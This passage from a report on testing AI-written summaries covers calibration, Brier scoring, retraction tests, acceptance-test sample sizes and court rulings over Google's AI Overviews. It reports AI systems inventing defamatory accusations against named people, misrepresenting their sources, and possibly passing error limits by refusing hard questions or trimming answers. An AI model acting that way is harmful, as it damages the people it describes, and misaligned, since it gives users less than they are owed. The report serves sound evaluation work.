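Averages can hide errors that cancel out. If all the readers of a summary start with a belief of 0.30 and should end at 0.46, but half end at 0.11 and half at 0.81, their average is correct even though each reader is off by 0.35. To detect such errors, the tester can ask readers for their belief both before and after reading, and calculate a separate benchmark for each of them. Asking beforehand may make people reluctant to change their answer, so it is safer to do this with only part of the sample.

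The questions should also cover what the summary left out. "Were the women less tired during the day?" would show whether readers had wrongly inferred a benefit because the summary didn't mention fatigue. "How likely is it that the supplement would help a man of 40?" would show whether they had applied the result to people unlike the women in the trial. A question about whether they would buy the supplement is also useful, since attitudes changed more consistently than intentions in the search experiment.

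It takes more readers to show that a summary leaves people with roughly accurate beliefs than to catch a gross exaggeration. With 400 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.25 in their answers, the margin of error is about 0.025 for each group's average and about 0.035 for the difference between two groups. That is precise enough for most purposes, but it applies to only one summary of one report. Testing a system that writes millions of summaries requires many different sources, each read by fewer people.

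### When a text is calibrated

Experts can't set a benchmark for every text. If the questions have answers that the tester can look up, another approach is to check whether readers' beliefs turn out to be right as often as they should. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, base a definition on this. They call a language model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For yes-or-no questions, this means that

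P(the claim is true | readers give it probability p) = p

for every p that readers state. Of all the claims to which readers give a probability of 0.7 after reading the model's text, 70% should be true.

This definition suits long texts because it doesn't require anyone to attach a number to each hedge. A paragraph might contain six claims, some with "probably", some with a percentage and some with no hedge. The tester only has to ask readers questions that the paragraph bears on and compare their forecasts with the correct answers. Calibration depends on the readers as well as the text, so the same paragraph could be calibrated for pharmacists but not for their patients.

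Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write such text. They first had it write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merged these into one paragraph that gave a level of confidence for each claim, based on how often the claim appeared. After Llama had learned to write in this style, they rewarded it when a simulated reader of its text made good forecasts. Human and simulated readers of the final model's text were about as accurate as readers of text from a version trained only to be accurate, and much better calibrated.

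That model is now several generations old, and most of the questions came from quizzes. The researchers also told readers to ignore anything they already knew. This isolates what the text conveys, but real readers of a health summary bring their own beliefs to it.

Calibration has a serious weakness as a test, because a text can pass without telling readers anything. Suppose 30% of sleep supplements work and a system writes "The evidence on sleep supplements is mixed" about all of them. Readers who know the 30% figure will give each supplement a 30% chance of working. They will be perfectly calibrated, but they won't be able to tell which supplements work. Band and colleagues point out the same problem for a model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence.

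### Scoring the forecasts

A proper scoring rule deals with this by grading each forecast against what turned out to be true. The Brier score is the simplest:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Suppose large trials later show that the sleep supplement doesn't work. A reader of the one-line summary who gave the claim a probability of 0.81 scores 0.66, and a reader who gave it the warranted 0.46 scores 0.21. If the supplement does work, the first reader scores 0.04 and the second 0.29, so the reader of the exaggerated line does better.

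One case therefore can't separate a good text from a lucky one. Over many cases with the same strength of evidence, if w is the warranted belief and q is the reader's belief, the average score is

w(1 − w) + (q − w)²

The text cannot reduce w(1 − w), which comes from the limits of the evidence. The term (q − w)² is the penalty for believing more or less than the evidence justifies. It is zero only when q equals w, so the rule is strictly proper, meaning that readers get the best average score only by holding exactly the warranted belief. In the sleep example, w(1 − w) is about 0.25, and the excess belief of 0.35 adds a penalty of about 0.12.

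Suppose 1,000 supplements have each been tested in one trial, and 300 of them work. The trial reports are strongly favourable for 111 supplements, of which 90 work; weakly favourable for 260, of which 120 work; and unfavourable for 629, of which 90 work. Three systems summarise the reports.

| What the system writes | Readers' beliefs | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The evidence is mixed" about every supplement | 0.30 | Yes | 0.210 |
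| An accurate account of each report | 0.81, 0.46 or 0.14 | Yes | 0.159 |
| "It improves sleep" for any favourable report, and an accurate account of the others | 0.81 or 0.14 | No | 0.190 |

The accurate system has the best score. The system that exaggerates beats the vacuous one because its readers can tell favourable reports from unfavourable ones. But of the 371 supplements that its readers rate at 0.81, only 210 (57%) work. A tester should report calibration along with the Brier score, since the score alone would not show that these readers are overconfident.

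Another strictly proper rule is the log loss, which Band and colleagues used in training. It penalises readers by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. A single reader who gives the right answer a probability of zero therefore makes the whole group's average penalty infinite. People do give answers of 0% and 100%, so Band and colleagues did not use log loss to evaluate readers. The Brier score is more practical for this because it cannot exceed 1 for a yes-or-no question.

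To score what readers believe, the tester needs questions whose answers the tester knows and the readers don't. For medical summaries, small trials that larger ones have since confirmed or overturned would be a good choice. The readers see a summary of the small trial and estimate whether the treatment works, and the tester scores them against the later evidence. The AI system must not have access to the later trials, or it may include their results in the summary.

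### Telling readers about a retraction

Two readers can hold the same belief for different reasons, and neither a benchmark nor a Brier score will show this. A tester can find out more by taking the evidence away. After readers have read the report or the summary and stated their belief, the tester tells them that the journal has retracted the trial because its data were unreliable, and asks again. If the trial was their only reason, they should return to roughly the belief of people who read nothing. The share of the change that survives is

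share kept = (belief after the notice − belief with no text) ÷ (belief before the notice − belief with no text)

With invented results for the sleep trial, the test might give these figures.

| What people read | Before the notice | After the notice | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full report | 0.58 | 0.36 | 21% |
| "The supplement improves sleep" | 0.81 | 0.66 | 71% |

Readers of the one-line summary might keep most of their belief after seeing a retraction notice because they never learned that it rested on a single trial. The wording of the notice therefore matters. A real notice might say that a journal has retracted a trial of a sleep supplement in 120 older women, and readers have to recognise that this affects what they believe. If the tester instead says "The text you just read was based on a retracted trial", readers don't need to make that connection, so the test is much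 easier to pass.

Some people will lower their answer after any bad news, or because they guess what the tester wants. To measure this, the tester can tell another group about the retraction of an unrelated trial, which should leave their belief unchanged. The tester can also give the notice to some of the people who read nothing. If their answers drop below 0.30, the notice itself counts against the supplement, perhaps because it suggests that the maker can't be trusted, and the other groups' answers should drop further too.

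Readers should return to their starting belief only when the retracted trial was the sole evidence. If a summary draws on ten independent trials and one with a likelihood ratio of 2 is withdrawn, readers should halve their odds, which would take someone from a probability of 0.80 to about 0.67. A reader who drops to 0.30 has overreacted, possibly because the summary didn't show how much evidence remains. The reason for the retraction also matters, since an authorship dispute doesn't affect the data.

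If the tester invents the retraction, they need to tell participants so at the end. Yiwei Xu and colleagues similarly debriefed people whose search pages had contained false information.

### Simulated readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so a developer may want to use language models in place of human readers. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it, and rated it again. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to predict each person's second rating from their first rating, their familiarity with the topic, their demographic details and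 a personality survey.

Five of the six models showed no statistically significant tendency to predict answers that were too high or too low, but their predictions for individuals could still be inaccurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. After this cancelling, GPT-5-Mini's average error was only 0.01 points, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. The other models' typical errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points.

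The models also revised their answers differently from people, who often kept their original answer but made larger changes when they revised it. The models made small changes more often. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to people's rankings, which is a serious problem for anyone using models to predict which of two summaries will mislead readers more.

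Wording also affected some models differently from people. Half the people saw a statement in favour of a basic income and half saw one against it. After they read the comments, support fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Gemini 3 Flash predicted a fall of 0.54 points for the people who saw the favourable statement and only 0.05 for the others.

All six models failed when they had to guess people's starting opinions from demographic and personality details. A developer who invents reader profiles and asks a model to play them is relying on the same kind of guess. Pohl and colleagues also found that removing the demographic and personality details usually made little difference when the model had the person's real first answer.

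These results seem to conflict with those of Band and colleagues, whose simulated readers closely matched people, but the tasks were very different. Band's readers had to ignore their own knowledge and work out how probable a text made an answer, and the text often stated a percentage. Pohl's participants were deciding what they themselves thought about a disputed subject. The size of the errors may not carry over from Reddit comments to AI summaries, but changing one's mind about a health claim is more like Pohl's task.

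Developers can reasonably use simulated readers to screen drafts. If a model reads a summary and wrongly concludes that the trial included men, the developer can fix the summary before paying anyone to read it. But models were swayed more than clinicians by spin in medical abstracts, so a simulated reader's 0.81 is not an estimate of what people will believe. To check the simulation, developers can ask people what they believe before and after reading a sample of texts, and compare their answers with the simulated ones. They should also test whether the simulation predicts those answers better than assuming that nobody changes their mind, which may be hard to beat when many people don't.

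### Mock pages and short delays

People in these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. In their search experiment, Yiwei Xu and colleagues chose the question, the links had invented addresses and didn't work, and half the participants finished the study in under five minutes. Someone deciding whether to give raw milk to a child might read more carefully, open a source or ask a doctor. They might also type a question that leans one way and get a summary that agrees with them. The effect outside the laboratory could therefore be smaller or larger than 0.25 standard deviations.

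Researchers could run a field experiment using Agarwal and Sen's browser extension, which already removes AI Overviews from the searches of a random group of people. They could add questions about the subjects people had searched for, and compare the answers of those who saw overviews with the answers of those who didn't. Participants would search for different things in their own searches, so the study would need far more of them, and the researchers would need a benchmark for at least the most common questions.

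The search experiment also measured attitudes only minutes after people had seen the page, so it is weak evidence of what they would think a month later. The effect might fade. Readers might also remember "the supplement improves sleep" but forget "in one small trial", so a carefully worded summary could do well when readers are tested the same day and badly when they are tested a few weeks later.

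To test this, researchers can ask some readers immediately and others after a week or a month. Each reader should answer only once, because answering may fix a belief that would otherwise have faded. The group that read nothing has to wait just as long, in case a news story about the supplement appears in the meantime. Researchers can also show the retraction notice after the delay, which is more realistic because journals often retract a paper long after people have read about it.

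## Setting limits, testing before release and assigning responsibility

Anyone who checks a summariser's sources, claims, certainty, emphasis and effect on readers will find some faults. They then have to decide which kinds of fault, and how many, they can accept in a system that the public will use. Existing standards help them decide which kinds to accept but give almost no guidance on how many.

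### What existing standards require

The BBC and the EBU published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) alongside their study of chatbots' answers about the news. It requires an answer to be accurate, to separate opinion from fact, to cite appropriate sources for its key claims, and to give the context readers need, including how certain a statement is. The toolkit lists 38 ways an answer can fail, 14 of which involve sources.

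Many of the toolkit's examples are small changes to true statements, which makes them useful for training reviewers. ChatGPT said there had been seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, but that was the figure for the UK alone. Copilot said NATO had 30 members, correctly citing a 2023 article that went out of date when Sweden joined in 2024. The toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure, so a chatbot can't do well by declining to answer.

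RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is guidance for people who find and combine studies in systematic reviews. Cochrane and three other review organisations backed it in a joint statement in 2025. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it doesn't make the review less rigorous. They must report how they used it, and they remain responsible for the result. The guidance relies on an expert checking the output, but experts rarely check search answers.

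AI developers also publish rules for their own models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to avoid factual errors, to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and not to mislead people by deliberately withholding important information. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says more about emphasis, ruling out false impressions created through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. Both companies' rules against misleading people are about deliberate deception, so a model that accidentally drops the fatigue result from the sleep summary arguably breaks neither.

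| Standard | How people test against it | Who can enforce it | Checks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC toolkit | Journalists rate answers by hand | Nobody, though developers can adopt it | Translation, effect on readers |
| RAISE | Reviewers validate a tool for the review at hand | Journals and review organisations that adopt it | Emphasis in answers for the public, effect on readers |
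| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI runs its own evaluations | OpenAI | A procedure for checking links against claims, effect on readers |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic runs its own evaluations | Anthropic | Choice of sources, a procedure for checking links against claims, effect on readers |

None of the four specifies a maximum error rate or explains how a translation should show whether a speaker saw something or only heard about it.

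### An acceptance test

The toolkit calls an issue significant if it could materially mislead the user, and a serious error can be defined the same way. Suppose a builder requires that fewer than 2% of answers contain a serious error. Reviewers check 149 answers, drawn at random from those the system gives to real questions, and the system passes only if none contains a serious error.

The sample has to be large enough that a bad system would rarely pass. If 2% of answers contain a serious error, each one drawn has a 0.98 chance of being clean. The chance that all 149 are clean is

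0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049

A system exactly at the limit therefore passes less than 5% of the time, and a worse one passes even less often. This is what 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% means. With 148 answers, a system at the limit would pass slightly more than 5% of the time. To find the number of answers needed for any other limit r, the builder divides ln(0.05) by ln(1 − r) and rounds up, which gives 299 for a limit of 1%.

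The test can also reject good systems. A system with serious errors in only 0.5% of its answers would fail more than half the time. Using a larger sample and allowing one or two errors makes the test fairer.

| Serious errors allowed | Answers needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 4.9% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 4.9% | 67% |
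| 2 | 313 | 5.0% | 79% |

The builder has to choose a row before seeing any results, because extending a failed test gives the system a second chance to pass. Repeating the whole test does the same. If a system with a true rate of 2% takes the 149-answer test ten times, with a new sample each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A release report should therefore include the number of attempts.

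These figures hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.6%, and the builder needs 186 clean answers instead of 149.

### Why the test samples answers

Errors cluster within answers, so checking 149 claims is a much weaker test than checking 149 answers. An AI Overview contains about 13 claims, so 149 claims could come from 12 overviews. If one overview in ten contained a serious error, five times the permitted rate, all 12 would still be free of serious errors 28% of the time, and a tester who counted claims could pass the system. Sampling claims also gives reviewers nowhere to record an omission, since the missing fatigue result isn't one of the summary's claims.

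Testing a question once isn't enough. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court's judgment in a case against Google, notes that the software writes a new answer to each query and doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. The sample should therefore come from the system's real traffic over several days, with repeated questions counted each time, so that a question asked by a thousand people has a thousand chances of being drawn.

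### Weighting errors by use

A 2% limit may be tolerable for film release dates, but for medicine doses it could mean that nearly one reader in fifty gets a dangerous answer. One way to set the limit for each use is to divide the acceptable expected harm per answer by the harm a serious error would do. In the table below, which uses invented weights, a wrong film date counts as 1 unit of harm and the builder accepts 0.02 units per answer.

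| Use | Harm of a serious error | Limit on the error rate | Answers that must all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film release dates | 1 | 2% | 149 |
| News | 2 | 1% | 299 |
| Accusations against a named person | 20 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Medicine doses | 100 | 0.02% | 14,978 |

Few builders could pay pharmacists to check 14,978 answers before each release, so with these weights, builders can't realistically test enough to justify letting a model write doses in its own words. They can instead have ordinary software copy the dose from the official leaflet, ask a pharmacist to approve each answer, or leave doses out of the product.

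Each use also needs its own sample. Suppose 5% of questions are about doses, 20% of the answers to those questions are dangerously wrong, and every other answer is fine. The overall error rate is then 1%, within the 2% limit, and a mixed sample of 149 would include only seven or eight dose questions.

How serious an error is depends on how people use the answer as well as on its topic. A wrong date may be trivial in a pub quiz, but a wrong appeal deadline may cause someone to lose their case. If it is unclear how people will use an answer, it is safer to assume the more serious use.

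### Testing again after an update

A pass applies only to the version tested. When Google moved its overviews to a newer Gemini model, their accuracy rose in Oumi's test, but the linked pages supported fewer of the accurate answers.

Developers should test the system again after any change to the language model, the search software or the system's hidden instructions. Running the old questions through both versions helps to show what has broken, but the decision to release should depend on a fresh random sample of questions, because developers may otherwise gradually tune the system to questions they already know. Developers who rent a model from another company should fix the version they use where they can, since a supplier's update could otherwise change their product suddenly.

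Errors like Copilot's about NATO can appear without any software update, because the facts change and old pages stay online. A system that answers questions about current events therefore needs regular tests.

### Short answers and refusals

A limit on errors rewards short answers. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being seriously wrong, 12% of answers with 13 claims would contain a serious error, compared with 3% of answers with three claims. An answer that says only "The supplement improves sleep" makes one claim, so it is unlikely to be marked wrong even if it leaves out important limitations. Reviewers therefore need to count a missing limitation as a serious error if it could materially mislead the reader.

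But including every limitation makes summaries longer, and people use them to save time. The one-sentence sleep summary that kept the report's scope and certainty took 26 words instead of four. A builder can list the items that each type of answer must contain, such as who took part in a trial and how large the effect was, and cut everything else first. If there is no time for those items in a spoken answer, a voice assistant could say, "There is one small trial of this supplement. Would you like to hear what it found?" This is shorter than the 26-word summary and leaves the conclusion for when there is time to explain it.

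A system can also pass a test by refusing difficult questions. The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking seems reasonable, but it doesn't specify how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid one wrong one. A release report should include both the error rate and the share of questions answered, and reviewers should check a sample of refusals.

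Refusals can also be inconsistent. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* reports on almost 4,500 searches that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch ran about three German state elections. Google showed AI overviews much less often for these searches than for non-political questions. Questions about polls never produced one, while questions about parties and candidates did 40 to 50% of the time. Overviews were also rarer for Saxony-Anhalt than for the other two states. Caution about elections is defensible, but voters can't tell why Google shows an overview for some questions and not others.

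### Comparing an answer with what people would otherwise read

Whether a system's refusal to answer protects readers depends on what they read instead. Suppose a cautious system answers 700 of 1,000 questions and makes 7 serious errors, while a less cautious one answers 950 and makes 19. Suppose also that everyone who gets no answer reads ordinary web pages.

| Share of readers the web pages mislead | People misled with the cautious system | People misled with the bolder system |
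|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 + 6 = 13 | 19 + 1 = 20 |
| 10% | 7 + 30 = 37 | 19 + 5 = 24 |

The bolder system has an error rate of 2%, so it would almost certainly fail the acceptance test. Yet it misleads fewer people if the alternatives are bad enough. This is the best argument for comparing AI answers with what people would otherwise read, which is seldom a careful review. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cite more credible sites than the rest of the first page does, which gives this argument some support.

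That finding is about the sources, though, and a system can misreport a good source. Readers who visit a forum can see that it is a forum and discount what they read, but an overview may present the forum's claim in the same tone as a hospital's. A system can also expose readers to claims that appear on no web page.

The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system is useful overall, but it shouldn't replace the limits on the most serious errors. A builder who relies on the comparison should measure it in a randomised experiment with readers.

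### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to people who typed the name of a Munich publishing business. The AI Overview for that search stated that the business was known for dubious practices, described its supposed subscription traps and advised customers on what to do. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), the software had confused the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

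On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court Munich I granted most of the injunction that the publishers had asked for. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the distinction in German law that decided the case. An ordinary search engine is an "indirect interferer", liable only if someone has notified it of an obvious violation, while a direct interferer is responsible for its own content. The court treated Google as a direct interferer because the overview used its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of its sources.

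The court also decided that Google could at least have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, without contacting their owners. A builder would run the same check before release to see whether the sources support the text.

Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't remove liability for it. It compared the overview to a front-page headline that makes sense on its own, for which a newspaper is liable even if many people never read the article inside. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

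The publishers had complained before they sued, so the court didn't have to decide whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint. The original text no longer appeared by the time of the ruling, but according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court still saw a risk of repetition because nothing prevented the algorithms from generating the same claims.

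Google announced an appeal, and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company as saying the case was about "specific and narrow errors". The dispute then ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms, according to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

### Other German cases

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over Google AI answers that had listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court found that Google didn't steer the content of the answers or appear to be using the brands in its own marketing. *KI Flash* (2026), a note by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the Berlin answers largely repeated what the search results contained, while the Munich overview went beyond its sources.

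In September 2026, the Regional Court of Aachen issued an injunction over Google's AI Mode. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that AI Mode had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, and Google replied that it would take no action. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* notes that the court relied on the Munich reasoning and acted without hearing Google first, so Google can still challenge the order. The proceedings in the answer were real, so a checker who confirmed them without checking whom they involved would have passed it.

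A Hamburg court order from September 2025 sets a narrower duty. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), Google isn't liable for every error, but it has to act once the affected party shows concretely that a statement is false. Vetrugno reports that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in a related unfair-competition case, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon have a chance to settle some of these questions.

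The cases show that builders need to plan for complaints as well as errors. The Munich publishers emailed an address that Google said couldn't handle their complaint. They then used the online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A company whose system writes about people needs staff who can compare a disputed answer with the saved source pages and who have a way to block a false claim however it is worded, since the système may phrase it differently the next time someone asks.

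The Munich court's reasoning also suggests how companies could divide responsibility for an AI system. If a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' records, the builder can test the summaries against the records before release, and the hospital can have a clinician check any that will affect treatment. They should agree in the contract who does each check, because otherwise each may assume that the other is doing it.

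### Defamation suits in the United States

World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that James Keene, a writer and television producer, sued Google over an AI Overview. It contained the false claim that he had murdered three women and was serving a life sentence. Keene had served 17 months for a marijuana offence and had met a suspected serial killer in prison. He says he warned Google repeatedly, and he is seeking at least $250 million. Google argued that people shouldn't take an overview as a statement of fact. On 14 September 2026, a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal, rejected two others and allowed Keene to file an amended complaint.

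OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the accusation. The Munich overview carried no such warning in its text, so the two courts judged different displays under different laws.

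### Duties to publishers and duties to readers

The publishers in the Munich case sued over statements about them in Google's overview. Publishers also complain that AI answers based on their pages reduce visits to those pages. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited, so a lost visit often means lost income. They also cite an estimate that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

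Competition authorities have mostly acted on this second complaint. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a real option to refuse. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for the company. In January 2026, it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and requiring Google to attribute content properly.

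Proper attribution helps readers as well as publishers. Letting publishers opt out could make answers worse if careful publishers leave and supplement sellers stay. Paying publishers wouldn't stop a system from leaving out qualifiers such as "may", and even a faithful summary could take away most of a publisher's visitors. A regulator that wants better answers therefore has to test them, whatever it decides about payment.

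The EU's AI Act does more to make the origin of a text clear than to ensure its accuracy. Most of Article 50 began to apply in August 2026. It requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

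The Act also sets stricter duties on accuracy and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but these don't apply yet and won't cover general search. Its preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that poses limited risk. That seems too relaxed for an asylum case, where a mistranslated verb ending can make a truthful person seem to contradict himself. The Munich court found that the Act added only a complaint to a supervisory authority to the publishers' existing rights, and it decided the case under ordinary German law.

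Defamation law protects the people an answer describes and competition law mainly protects publishers, so a reader who takes a wrong dose may be unable to rely on either. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning would apply to an AI-written answer.
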